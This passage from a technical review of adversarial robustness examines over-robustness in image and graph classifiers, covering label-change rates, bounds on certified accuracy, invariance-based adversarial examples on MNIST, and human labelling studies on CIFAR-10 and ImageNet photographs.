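The harm from an over-large radius depends on the label-change rate v, the share of test inputs whose true label can change within ε. A simple rule combines v with the certified accuracy c. It follows from the definitions by arithmetic and is not a published theorem.

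For an input that counts towards c, the prediction is correct throughout the ball exactly when no label change lies within ε. So the share of inputs that are certified and correct throughout the ball equals c minus the overlap between the two groups. The overlap is at most v, which gives a lower limit of c − v (or zero, if that is negative). The share can't exceed c, and it can't exceed 1 − v, because it contains only inputs without a label change. Therefore

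c − v ≤ share certified and correct throughout the ball ≤ min(c, 1 − v).

With c at 90% and v at 20%, the share is between 70% and 80%. It is 70% if the method certifies every input whose label can change, and 80% if the label can change for all of the 10% of inputs without a certificate. An uncertified input can be correct throughout its ball if the prediction changes where the true label does, but the rule doesn't count it because nothing has been proved about it.

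The overlap is at least c + v − 1, or 10% in this example. Once certified accuracy is above 1 − v, some certificates must guarantee wrong answers, and every further gain in certified accuracy adds more of them. Even a perfect classifier can't have certified accuracy above 1 − v, which is why the one in the three-switch example failed on half the inputs.

In practice v is hard to measure, because searching for label changes can only show that v is at least a certain value. If researchers find label-changing edits for 20% of the images, then v is at least 20% and the upper limit is at most 80%. To show that v is no higher than 20%, they would have to prove that no such edits exist for the other 80% of the images, and failing to find any doesn't prove this.

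In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) avoid this difficulty by generating artificial data from a known formula. Their classifiers label the nodes of a network, such as the users of a social network, from each node's features and connections. An attacker may add or remove a few connections. In the randomly generated networks, two nodes of the same class are about four times as likely to be connected as two nodes of different classes. Because the researchers know the formula, they can calculate a node's most probable class after any change, and they treat that class as the true label.

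The table shows their results for networks where a node's own features identify its class 68.4% of the time. The last column shows the result of applying the accounting rule.

| Connections the attacker may change | Nodes whose true label can change (v) | Most that can be certified and correct throughout (1 − v) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 74.3% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 53.2% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 33.4% |

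The figures are lower bounds on v because they come from only one way of using each budget, though the other attacks tested gave similar results. A classifier robust to every set of three changes would be wrong on 47% of the altered networks in the study.

Over-robustness is robustness that extends past the point where the correct label changes. In one study, every graph neural network tested had it. For one common type, it made up 30.3% of the measured robustness when features were less informative and an attacker could change as many connections as the node had. The study also proves that, in its setting, accuracy and robustness no longer conflict when robustness is counted only up to the label change. The figures come from artificial graphs with few connections per node and don't carry over to photographs.

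### Three small cases

On a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits, a classifier that always answers "3" has a certified accuracy of 10% at any radius. Once the radius is large enough that every 3 can be changed into something else, the classifier is wrong somewhere in the ball around each 3, but its certified accuracy is still 10%. An attack that looks for changed predictions finds nothing, although the low accuracy still shows that the classifier is poor.

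Jacobsen and colleagues consider an MNIST classifier that sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1, then passes the result to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding barely affects accuracy. It also makes the classifier very robust to L∞ perturbations, because a blank pixel has to rise by 0.5 before the network's input changes. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes flip sooner.

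An attacker can fool the classifier by adding the missing strokes of a 4 to an image of a 1, in grey with a pixel value of 0.49. People see a 4 with some strokes paler than others. Rounding erases the new strokes, so the network receives the original 1 and classifies it as a 1 with the same confidence as before.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified their MNIST radius of 0.25 on the grounds that rounding would restore every pixel. The same reasoning would justify any radius up to 0.5. It assumes that the true label depends only on the rounded image, but people also use shades of grey to recognize a digit. The assumption may do little harm at 0.25, since Goodfellow and colleagues reported that people read such images easily, but it fails at 0.49.

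In the two-spheres task, the inputs are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. The classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A perfect classifier compares the point's distance from the centre with 1.15. Jacobsen and colleagues study a classifier that ignores ten of the 500 coordinates and measures length with the other 490. In a typical point, the ten ignored coordinates contribute about 2% of the squared length, so the measured lengths are close to 0.99 and 1.29. A threshold near 1.13 separates them, and accuracy on test data is almost 100%.

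An attacker can start with a point on the inner sphere, leave the 490 measured coordinates alone, and stretch the ten ignored ones until the point is on the outer sphere, a change of about 0.7 in L2. The true label is now "outer", but the classifier's measurement hasn't changed, so it still outputs "inner", which makes the new point an invariance-based adversarial example. Moving the original point straight outwards to the outer sphere is a change of only 0.3, but it also stretches the measured coordinates, so the classifier outputs the correct label.

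Starting from a point on the outer sphere, the attacker shrinks the measured coordinates until their length is just under the threshold, and stretches the ignored ones to keep the point on the outer sphere. This takes a change of about 0.5. The true label is still "outer" but the prediction flips to "inner", so the new point is a sensitivity-based adversarial example.

Each attack works on only one sphere. A point on the inner sphere never has a measured length above 1, so moving it along that sphere can't change its prediction. A point that the classifier places on the outer sphere has a measured length above 1.13, so it can't reach the inner sphere without changing its measured length. A tester who used only sensitivity attacks on points from the inner sphere would find no errors.

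### Why test accuracy stays high

The rounding classifier and the sphere classifier both have high test accuracy, and so do real models trained with radii that are too large. Tramèr and colleagues ask how such a model can fit its training data and why it does well on new data.

Fitting requires that no two training images with different labels lie within ε of each other. If the prediction must be constant on the whole ε-ball around each image, they must be more than 2ε apart, because overlapping balls would share a point that needs two labels. So if the true label can change within ε, the training set must be missing the images in between. MNIST lacks these images. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even infinitely many such digits might not include their altered ones.

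Their explanation for new data is that the dataset contains "overly robust" features, which predict the label well, resist large perturbations and have little to do with what the label means. They build a small model of this. A hidden value z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input has these features:

- x₁ = z/2. Its sign is the true label.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
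- d further features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

The parameter k represents how varied real-world data is, and a larger k means that x₂ matches the true label less often. At k = 100, x₂ matches it 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Datasets are less varied than real-world data because their makers discard odd examples and standardise the rest. The model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. With α = 0.02, x₂ matches the true label 99% of the time.

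A perturbation of more than 0.5 in L∞ can change the sign of x₁, and therefore the true label. Changing the sign of x₂ requires a perturbation of more than 1. The table compares two classifiers, one for each feature, on the tidy data and leaves out labelling errors.

| | Uses x₁ | Uses x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 100% | 99% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.4, by the original label | 100% | 99% |
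| Robust accuracy at radius 0.99, by the original label | 0% | 99% |
| Agreement with the true label under attack at radius 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

The usual score ranks the right classifier first at a radius of 0.4, but at 0.99 it ranks the wrong one first by 99 points. Training for the larger radius would shift a model from relying on x₁ to relying on x₂. Under the accounting rule, c is 99% and v is 100%, so no input is classified correctly throughout its ball. Ordinary test data can't reveal this error, because x₂ nearly always agrees with the true label in that data.

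Tramèr and colleagues add a small share of wrong labels to the model, which their 99% figure leaves out. With 1% of labels wrong, the x₂ classifier scores 98%. In the model as they define it, the sign of x₁ gives the true label exactly and the wrong labels are random, so no classifier can beat one that uses x₁ alone. Their claim that the most accurate classifier on the tidy data would use the d weak features, and so fail under tiny perturbations, therefore doesn't hold. It could hold if x₁ were hard to learn, an alternative they mention in a footnote. The result about x₂ doesn't depend on that claim.

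They suggest the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as a real example of such a feature. In MNIST, this count is a fairly good sign of an 8 and remains one under L∞ perturbations of 0.4. It is presumably much less useful for recognizing an 8 in handwriting in general, because it also depends on the pen and the size of the writing.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Gourdeau and colleagues prove this using an example with two switches that always match in the data. The true label equals the value of one switch, but no sample can show which one. When an attacker flips one switch, the two possible rules give different answers, so any classifier is wrong under one of them. Any learner therefore has an exact-in-the-ball risk of at least 50% at a radius of one switch under one of the two rules.

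Later work on photographs supports the idea that robust training shifts models towards features of this sort. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analyse a linear model with "core" features, which determine the output, and "spurious" ones, which only correlate with it. Adversarial training in L2 makes the model rely more on the spurious features, because an attacker must then spread a limited budget over more features. In L∞ the limit applies to each feature separately, so the shift appears only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones. The model of Tramèr and colleagues meets that condition, since x₂ is twice as large as x₁. Moayeri and colleagues also tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks and found that they relied more on backgrounds than ordinary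 classifiers did, especially after L2 training. These results don't show that the true label of any photograph changes within the radii those models used.

Excessive invariance also has causes other than an over-large radius. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from one photograph and moves step by step towards another, removing from each step the part that would change the classifier's confidence. In one case, the method turned a goose into what people would clearly call a Scottish terrier, while a normally trained network remained highly confident that it was a goose. That network had no robust training, so an over-large training radius could not have caused its error. The method also worked on an adversarially trained network, but the changes were far larger than the radius used in its training,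 so they violate no certificate.

### Data augmentation as a partial remedy

If a misleading feature predicts the label only because the dataset is tidy, data augmentation should help. It makes the data less tidy by adding altered copies of the training images with their original labels. In the small model, giving x₂ a random sign in each copy would reduce the x₂ classifier to 50% accuracy and leave x₁ as the only reliable feature. No classifier could then do well at a radius of 0.99, and the poor scores would show that the radius is too large.

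Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST with L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. For each training image, they sampled ten small rotations and shifts, attacked each copy within the radius, and trained on the most damaging result. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they started with a radius of 0.2 and raised it in stages. As the small model predicts, robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the radius grew. The augmented models agreed with people more often on digits altered within a radius of 0.4 to change how people read them.

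The improvement was partial, and models trained at large radii still did worse on those altered digits than a network with no defence. This is likely because rotating and shifting a digit disrupts features based on position and slant but hardly changes the amount of ink. Removing every overly robust feature would require knowing what they all are.

A more direct approach is to train on the altered digits. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) generated 500 such digits with an algorithm and had ten people label each one. They tested each network on 100 sensitivity-based examples at an L∞ radius of 0.3 and on 100 invariance-based examples made by hand.

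| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Sensitivity-based examples only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Sensitivity-based, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds at once lowered accuracy on sensitivity-based examples by about 10 points, compared with training on those alone, and raised accuracy on invariance-based examples by 13. With 100 test images of each kind, differences of a few points could be due to chance. The results also fluctuated during training, and at one earlier stage the same network scored 87% and 76%. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the ordinary network on the 500 altered digits with labels assigned by the algorithm instead of by people, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

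## The digit experiments that broke a certified model

To show that a real certificate guarantees wrong answers, researchers must find an image inside a certified ball that people read as a different object. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images by altering several hundred MNIST digits and asking 40 people to label them. They tested a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. The network agreed with people only 12% of the time on the digits the researchers had altered by hand within that radius.

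The five researchers used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large perturbations, and many researchers considered robustness on it close to solved. They had presented an earlier version of the work at a 2019 workshop, with Jacobsen as first author. That version included the same basic attack and a human study, but it covered only L0 changes and L∞ changes of 0.3 and didn't test a certified model.

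### How the digits were altered

The attack is meant to find the label-change distance by searching for a small change that gives a digit a new true label. It doesn't use a classifier, because human labels are expensive and the researchers wanted one set of altered digits for testing every model.

Suppose the starting image is an 8. The program takes the training images of all the other digits and makes many copies of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, slanted by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. These transformations should not change which digit an image shows. The program then picks the copy closest to the 8 in the chosen norm. In the example Tramèr and colleagues show, this copy is a 3.

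Replacing the 8 with the 3 would change more pixels than necessary, because some of the differences come only from handwriting. For L0, the program therefore lists the pixels that differ by more than half the range and groups them into clusters. It tries every combination of clusters (three clusters give eight combinations), and a generative network scores how plausible each result looks as a digit of the new class. This step halves the number of changed pixels on average. Successful attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

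The L∞ version is simpler. It uses target digits that give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 when starting from a 1, and moves each pixel by at most ε towards its value in the closest copy. At a radius of 0.4, a blank pixel that should become ink reaches only 0.4, so the new strokes are grey.

The program altered 100 random test digits under an L0 constraint and under L∞ limits of 0.3 and 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on each pixel.

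### How often people changed their answer

Each of the 40 labellers classified 100 images, half of them unaltered. That gives 2,000 labels for the altered images, or roughly five per image. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of an image's labellers agreed on a digit other than the original, which would usually mean four people out of five. All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

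| Alteration | Images with a new human label |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The first two automated rates are probably too high for the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues write that 55 of the 100 L0 images got a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 produced no agreement, which adds up to 107. The workshop version by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text, which adds up to 100, but its table also gives 55%. For L∞ 0.3, the text gives 14 images and the table gives 21%. The higher figures most likely count every image whose most common label was new, even if fewer than 70% of people chose it. Both papers use that looser rule to select images for testing models. The 37% at L∞ 0.4 may also be based on it.

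Apart from sampling error, each rate is a lower bound on the label-change rate v, and the bound can be weak. At a radius of 0.4, the program changed the label of 37% of its digits, while a person with an image editor changed 88%. Anyone who relied on the program alone would have concluded that most digits were safe at that radius.

The hand-made rate also rises steeply between 0.3 and 0.4. Contrast probably explains much of this. At 0.3, an editor can fade old ink from 1 to 0.7 and raise blank pixels from 0 to 0.3, which leaves the old strokes 0.4 brighter than the new ones. At 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the gap is only 0.2. It disappears at 0.5, where Mądry and colleagues noted that an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

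With only 50 images, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 76% to 94% for the 88% rate and 16% to 40% for the 26% rate. Only one person made the edits, so a more skilled editor might have achieved higher rates at both radii. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digit classes easier to attack than others, which they point out makes it hard to set one radius for a whole dataset.

An earlier human study shows why the purpose of an edit matters. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), the researchers altered MNIST digits to fool a classifier, then asked people whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. When the attack changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, or 112 out of 784, people classified 90% of the images correctly, compared with 95.3% for unaltered digits. Edits meant to change the label often need only about 26 pixels, so the L0 radius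 of 100 pixels that this result seems to support would be too large. Testing people only on images made to fool a model will therefore overestimate the largest safe radius.

### The certified model

Tramèr and colleagues broke a network trained with a method called CROWN-IBP. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes the method, which combines interval bound propagation with a pass that works backwards from the final scores. The backward pass bounds each unit above and below with straight lines, which retain some of the relationships between units that interval arithmetic discards. The training objective mixes the two bounds and shifts weight to the interval bound as the radius grows.

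They report verified error, the share of test images for which the computed bound fails to rule out a wrong prediction. For their three large MNIST networks at a radius of 0.4, it ranged from 12.06% to 12.74%, so certified accuracy was at least 87%. An actual attack on the best of the three caused errors on 9.47% of the images, so this network's true robust accuracy by the original labels is between 87.9% and 90.5%. The bound is fairly tight, and the proof is valid.

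Tramèr and colleagues ran a pre-trained model from this work on all 100 automated digits at radius 0.4, including those whose label hadn't changed. Its predictions matched the original test labels 96% of the time, which is consistent with the certificate, but matched the human labels 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made digits, the model agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing among ten digits.

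A model that almost never changes its prediction would produce agreement figures like these. People gave a new label to 37% of the automated digits and 88% of the hand-made ones, which leaves 63% and 12% with the original label. The hand-made result is consistent with a model that kept the original label on all 50 images and was right only on the six that people still gave the original label.

Tramèr and colleagues call this a break of the defence, though they accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The model's predictions stayed the same within 0.4, as certified, but it was wrong to assume that they would also be correct there.

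The accounting rule from the previous section extends this to the whole test set. With c at 87% and v at 88% or more, at most 12% of test digits can be certified and correct throughout the ball. The rule gives no useful lower limit on that share, because v could be higher than the researchers measured. The overlap, c + v − 1, is at least 75%, so for about three quarters of test digits, the certificate guarantees a wrong answer on some other digit inside the ball. If the true v is at the low end of its interval, 76%, the overlap is still 63%.

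### The same arithmetic at a radius of 0.3

Few papers now report results at 0.4, but 0.3 remains a standard MNIST radius. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, compared six certified training methods after tuning them all in the same way. At 0.3, every method had a certified accuracy between 93.64% and 93.95%. Applying the accounting rule to the best of them, and to the model from Zhang and colleagues at 0.4, gives these limits:

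| Radius and source of v | c | v, at least | Certified and correct throughout, at most | Certified but wrong somewhere in the ball, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, automated | 94% | 21% | 79% | 15% |
| 0.3, by hand | 94% | 26% | 74% | 20% |
| 0.4, automated | 87% | 37% | 63% | 24% |
| 0.4, by hand | 87% | 88% | 12% | 75% |

The 15% in the first row falls to 8% under the stricter count of 14 changed digits at 0.3. The hand-made figure also has a wide interval, and its low end gives 10% instead of 20%. Even so, certified accuracy at 0.3 appears to be so high that every further gain adds certificates that guarantee an error. The six methods differ by about 0.3 percentage points, far less than the share of digits whose label can change.

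Zhang and colleagues trained their large networks at a radius of 0.4 and used the same networks for their results at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their best certified accuracy at 0.3, 92.98%, therefore comes from a network trained to keep its prediction at a radius where a person can change most digits. Training at a larger radius than the certified one can improve the score, and a reader who sees only the certified radius won't know that the training radius was larger.

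### Six models compared

Tramèr and colleagues also compared an undefended network with five defences that have no certificate in this test. L0 Sparse uses a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white. The other two are adversarially trained networks from Mądry and colleagues, one for an L∞ radius of 0.3 and one for an L2 radius of 2.

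The table shows how often each model agreed with people on the altered digits that people gave a new label. The percentages match the numbers of successful attacks; for example, 33% in the second column is 7 of 21 images. An asterisk marks digits whose changes fall outside the set the defence was designed for, so an error on them doesn't count as breaking it.

| Model | L0 (55 images) | L∞ 0.3 (21 images) | L∞ 0.4 (37 images) |
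|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| L∞ training, radius 0.3 | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| L2 training, radius 2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

All six models were 99% accurate on unaltered digits, so ordinary test accuracy does not reveal these differences. The models rank very differently on the usual robustness score. Under sensitivity-based attacks at a radius of 0.4, Binary-ABS kept the original label 60% of the time and the undefended network 0%. On the digits that people relabelled at the same radius, Binary-ABS was right about 3 out of 37 and the undefended network about 19.

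The L0 column supports the trade-off less clearly. Tramèr and colleagues call L0 Sparse, Binary-ABS and the L2-trained network the three models most robust in L0, and these three agree with people least. But in their own tests, ABS resists L0 attacks slightly more often than the L2-trained network (43% against 40%) and agrees with people about twice as often. The L∞-trained network has no measured resistance to L0 attacks, yet it agrees with people less than the undefended network does. L0 robustness therefore can't be the only reason models disagree with people.

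The undefended network also does badly. At 0.3 it misclassified about two thirds of the relabelled digits, though nobody had trained it to ignore changes of that size. Some of those digits are ambiguous even to people, since the looser rule seems to have let in images on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. The effect of robust training is therefore the gap between the defended and undefended models, which is at most seven images in the 0.3 column.

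The choice of undefended network affects that gap too. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues reported that their undefended baseline agreed with people on 54% of the L0 images and 0% of the L∞ images. ABS, at 58%, and the L∞-trained network, at 56%, did slightly better than that baseline on the L0 images, and no model could do worse than it on the L∞ images. The finding that every defence does worse than no defence appeared only in 2020, when the baseline was a ResNet-18, a common image network.

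The attack makes the defences look better than they are because it isn't tailored to any model. An attacker with access to a model could generate many edits that change the true label and keep only those that don't change the model's prediction.

### Training at larger and smaller radii

A fairer comparison keeps the network architecture fixed and varies only the training radius. Tramèr and colleagues did this with adversarial training at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. To speed up convergence, they limited the attack to a third of the radius at the start of training. The table shows the robust accuracy of four of these networks, judged by the original labels:

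| Training radius | Under attack at 0.3 | Under attack at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

By these scores, 0.4 is the best training radius, but accuracy on the digits that people had relabelled fell as the training radius grew. The same happened with L0 changes. For these, the researchers trained networks with L1 as a stand-in for L0. L1 is a norm that adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. Raising the L1 radius from 5 to 15 increased accuracy on the original labels under a 25-pixel attack from 41% to 65%, but lowered agreement with people on the relabelled digits.

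Resistance to attacks mostly stops at the training radius, as the drop from 92% to 7% in the third row shows, but excessive invariance extends further. A network trained at 0.2 made more errors than an undefended one on relabelled digits at 0.3 and above, even though it had almost no resistance to ordinary attacks of that size.

Some harm appeared even in networks trained at radii below 0.1, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that robustness within conservative limits also causes excessive invariance. This doesn't show that 0.1 is too large a radius for a certificate, because the relabelled digits were far outside that radius. The L∞ attacks always used their full budget, which put the digits 0.3 or 0.4 away from the originals. A small enough radius prevents certified errors, but the training used to obtain the certificate may still make the model worse on larger changes.

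### Replications and replies

Tramèr and colleagues released their attack code and precomputed examples, which lets other researchers test new models on the same digits. The image editor used for the more effective hand-made attack isn't publicly available, so repeating that attack would take more work.

Rauter and colleagues tested the networks described in the previous section on the released hand-made digits. Their ordinary network agreed with people 80.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the one they had adversarially trained at 0.3. Both networks had the same architecture, so the choice of baseline can't explain the difference. This confirms the effect on newly trained networks, but only on the same digits and at one radius. Figures such as 57.9% can't come from a single test on 100 images, so they are presumably averages.

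The same study found that the labels the attack algorithm assigns to its own output are unreliable. This would be expected from the 2020 human study, in which people saw a new digit in some of the algorithm's images and the original digit in others. It also makes v hard to estimate automatically, since counting every output of the attack as a label change would give a rate of 100%.

Rauter and colleagues also calculated that their combined training, which uses both kinds of adversarial example, is the best choice when between 43% and about 90% of the attacks a model faces are invariance-based. Below that range, ordinary adversarial training has higher overall accuracy, and above it, a network with no defence is best. The calculation assumes that every input is an attack, and the exact thresholds are uncertain because there were so few test images.

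*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) responds to the trade-off by dividing the images in a ball into those that keep the original true label and those that don't. This division depends only on the image, the radius and the oracle, so it applies before any model is trained. Under this division, a model should keep its prediction only on the first group, but telling the two groups apart still requires the oracle.

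Evidence from outside MNIST is more mixed. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training of photograph classifiers made a ResNet-50 network more invariant overall but made DeiT-S, a network with a different design, less invariant.

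## Label changes at standard radii in photographs and text

A digit's label is easy to change because a stroke or two separates a 3 from an 8. Turning a photograph of a horse into one of a dog seems to need a much larger change. Tramèr and colleagues expected photographs to show the same conflict between the two kinds of error once classifiers for them became more robust. By 2024, CIFAR-10 models were robust enough for researchers to look for this conflict at the standard radius of 8/255.

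### CIFAR-10 at 8/255

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated why accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had stalled at about 71%, when the best accuracy on unaltered images is close to 100%. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted curves that predict robust accuracy from the amount of computation. The curves level off near 90%, so a gap would remain even with unlimited computation. Under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the *RobustBench* leaderboard runs, their best network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly and misclassified the other 2,629.

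The team suspected that some attacked images no longer matched their labels. Three members classified the attacked versions of all 2,629 images and marked each answer as high or low confidence, then did the same for the originals. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

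The invalid images are of two kinds. In 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the picture clearly shows an object of another class. The rest are ambiguous and show no clear object. Applied to the whole test set, these figures give the following split:

| Result under attack at 8/255 | Images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Network right | 7,371 | 73.7% |
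| Network wrong, original object still recognisable | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, image clearly shows another class | about 284 | 2.8% |

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the images that had fooled the network. If they had also labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and the people's to 96.46%.

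### What the count means for a certificate

On the roughly 284 altered images that clearly show another class, the network changed its answer along with the human raters. The benchmark still counts these answers as errors because it uses the original labels. If a network labels one of the original photographs correctly and has a certificate of radius 8/255 there, it must give the altered version the same label, which is a mistake because most raters saw another class. This applies to about 2.8% of the test set.

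Adding the ambiguous images brings the share to about 7.3%. These images belong to the oracle's garbage class, so they don't count as label changes. A certificate that covers one isn't wrong, but it guarantees a stable prediction on an image that people can't label.

With v at 2.8%, the accounting rule implies that at most 97.2% of the test images can be certified and correct throughout the ball. The best certified accuracy at this radius is only about 40%, so all of the certificates could be correct, unlike on MNIST. A few could still be wrong if they cover photographs whose label can change.

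At 8/255, the best photograph classifiers are still mostly too sensitive, whereas the certified digit model was too stable. Bartoldson and colleagues' network misclassified nearly seven attacked images in which people could still recognise the original object for every one that clearly showed another class.

However, preliminary results from the same study show that the attacks used during training can also create invalid images, in which the object itself has changed. Adversarial training keeps the original label for these images, so it may already be teaching the network the wrong label for a few images.

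### Why 2.8% could be too high or too low

The few raters were all members of the research team. GPT-4 was less reliable than they were, getting 44% of the attacked images right.

Some of the 284 images may never have changed their label. The network misclassified 6.32% of the unaltered test images, so about 632 of the 2,629 were errors before any attack. The raters also misread more than a tenth of the original versions. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and a few probably looked like another class from the start. The true share of label changes could therefore be below 2.8%.

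There are stronger reasons to think the share for the whole test set is higher. AutoAttack searches for images that fool a particular network, not for images that look different to people. At a radius of 0.4 on digits, a person who set out to change the label succeeded far more often than an algorithm did. Nobody has tried the equivalent on CIFAR-10 with an image editor and an 8/255 limit.

The assumption about the other 7,371 images matters even more. The network kept the right label on these under attack, and nobody checked what people saw in the attacked versions. Any attacked version that showed another class would be an invariance-based adversarial example. The study could find a label change only where the network had changed its prediction, so it doesn't measure how often the network keeps a label after the class has changed.

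The corrected score of 79.49% has a related bias. Bartoldson and colleagues removed invalid images only from the network's failures, which can only raise its score. If 300 of its 7,371 successes were also invalid, removing them would lower the score to 78.8%.

They support their count by noting that human accuracy, at 90.46%, almost equals the ceiling of their fitted curves. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the human figure counts people as correct on every image where this network succeeded, and the remaining images come from attacks on this network. A different network would have produced a different figure.

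### Why attacks on robust models mislead people

Researchers have looked at attacked photographs for a decade and mostly seen faint noise. The pictures in the 2024 study look different because an attack changes whatever the network relies on. An ordinary network relies partly on patterns that mean nothing to people, so the attack adds those patterns. A robust network ignores many of them, so the attack has to alter features that people also look at.

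Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether small changes to a photograph can change the class people see in it. They used 224 × 224 pixel photographs from nine animal classes and chose the changes with different versions of one network, ResNet-50. One version had ordinary training, and the others had adversarial training at L2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. People recruited online saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine classes.

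Changes chosen by the ordinary network hardly affected people's answers. Changes of L2 length 30 chosen by the network trained at radius 3 moved about 90% of answers away from the original class. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference, so the short display doesn't explain the result.

When people no longer choose the original class, the animal may only have become hard to see. To address this, a second experiment aimed each change at a target class. When the changes had an L2 length of 30, people picked the target class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the target class, up to the same length, did not have this effect. Many of these photographs therefore have a label-change distance of at most 30 in L2.

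A change of length 30, spread evenly over the picture, shifts every colour value by about 20/255. That length is ten times the largest ImageNet radius discussed so far for randomized smoothing, which is 3. Smoothing could not certify a radius of 30 in practice, because with the usual 100,000 noisy copies it would need noise with a standard deviation of nearly eight times the full pixel range. So the experiment does not show that any published ImageNet certificate is wrong.

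Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their limit because people's answers are stable under random changes up to that length. However, stability under random changes is little evidence of stability in the worst case.

Gaziv and colleagues also found that disrupting people's answers typically took about twice as large a change as disrupting a robust network's answers to the same degree. This fits the CIFAR-10 count, in which most of the network's errors were on pictures that people could still recognize.

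Smaller changes can influence people without changing the label they give. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Each pixel value changed by at most 2/255 to 16/255, depending on the trial, and people could look for as long as they wanted. They favoured the copy that neural networks rated as more cat-like, with an average bias of roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. The photograph might show something else, and people could choose a copy without believing that it showed a cat, so these results don't count as label changes, even at 16/255.

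At 32/255, people chose between the true class and the class the attack aimed at. With brief viewing, their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than on control images, which had the same perturbation flipped upside down. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people made errors on 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. Most people therefore still saw the original animal at a radius four times the CIFAR-10 standard. The choice of network probably explains much of the contrast with Gaziv and colleagues' 90%, since the changes they computed with an ordinary network barely affected people.

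Forced choices can also exaggerate how far people and networks agree. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement on adversarial images fell to near chance after the experiments controlled for which images people saw and which answers they could choose. People often made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Gaziv and colleagues offered nine animals and no "none of these" option, so some of their 90% must be guesses of this kind. Guessing is less likely to explain the 60% who chose the intended animal.

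### Larger L∞ radii

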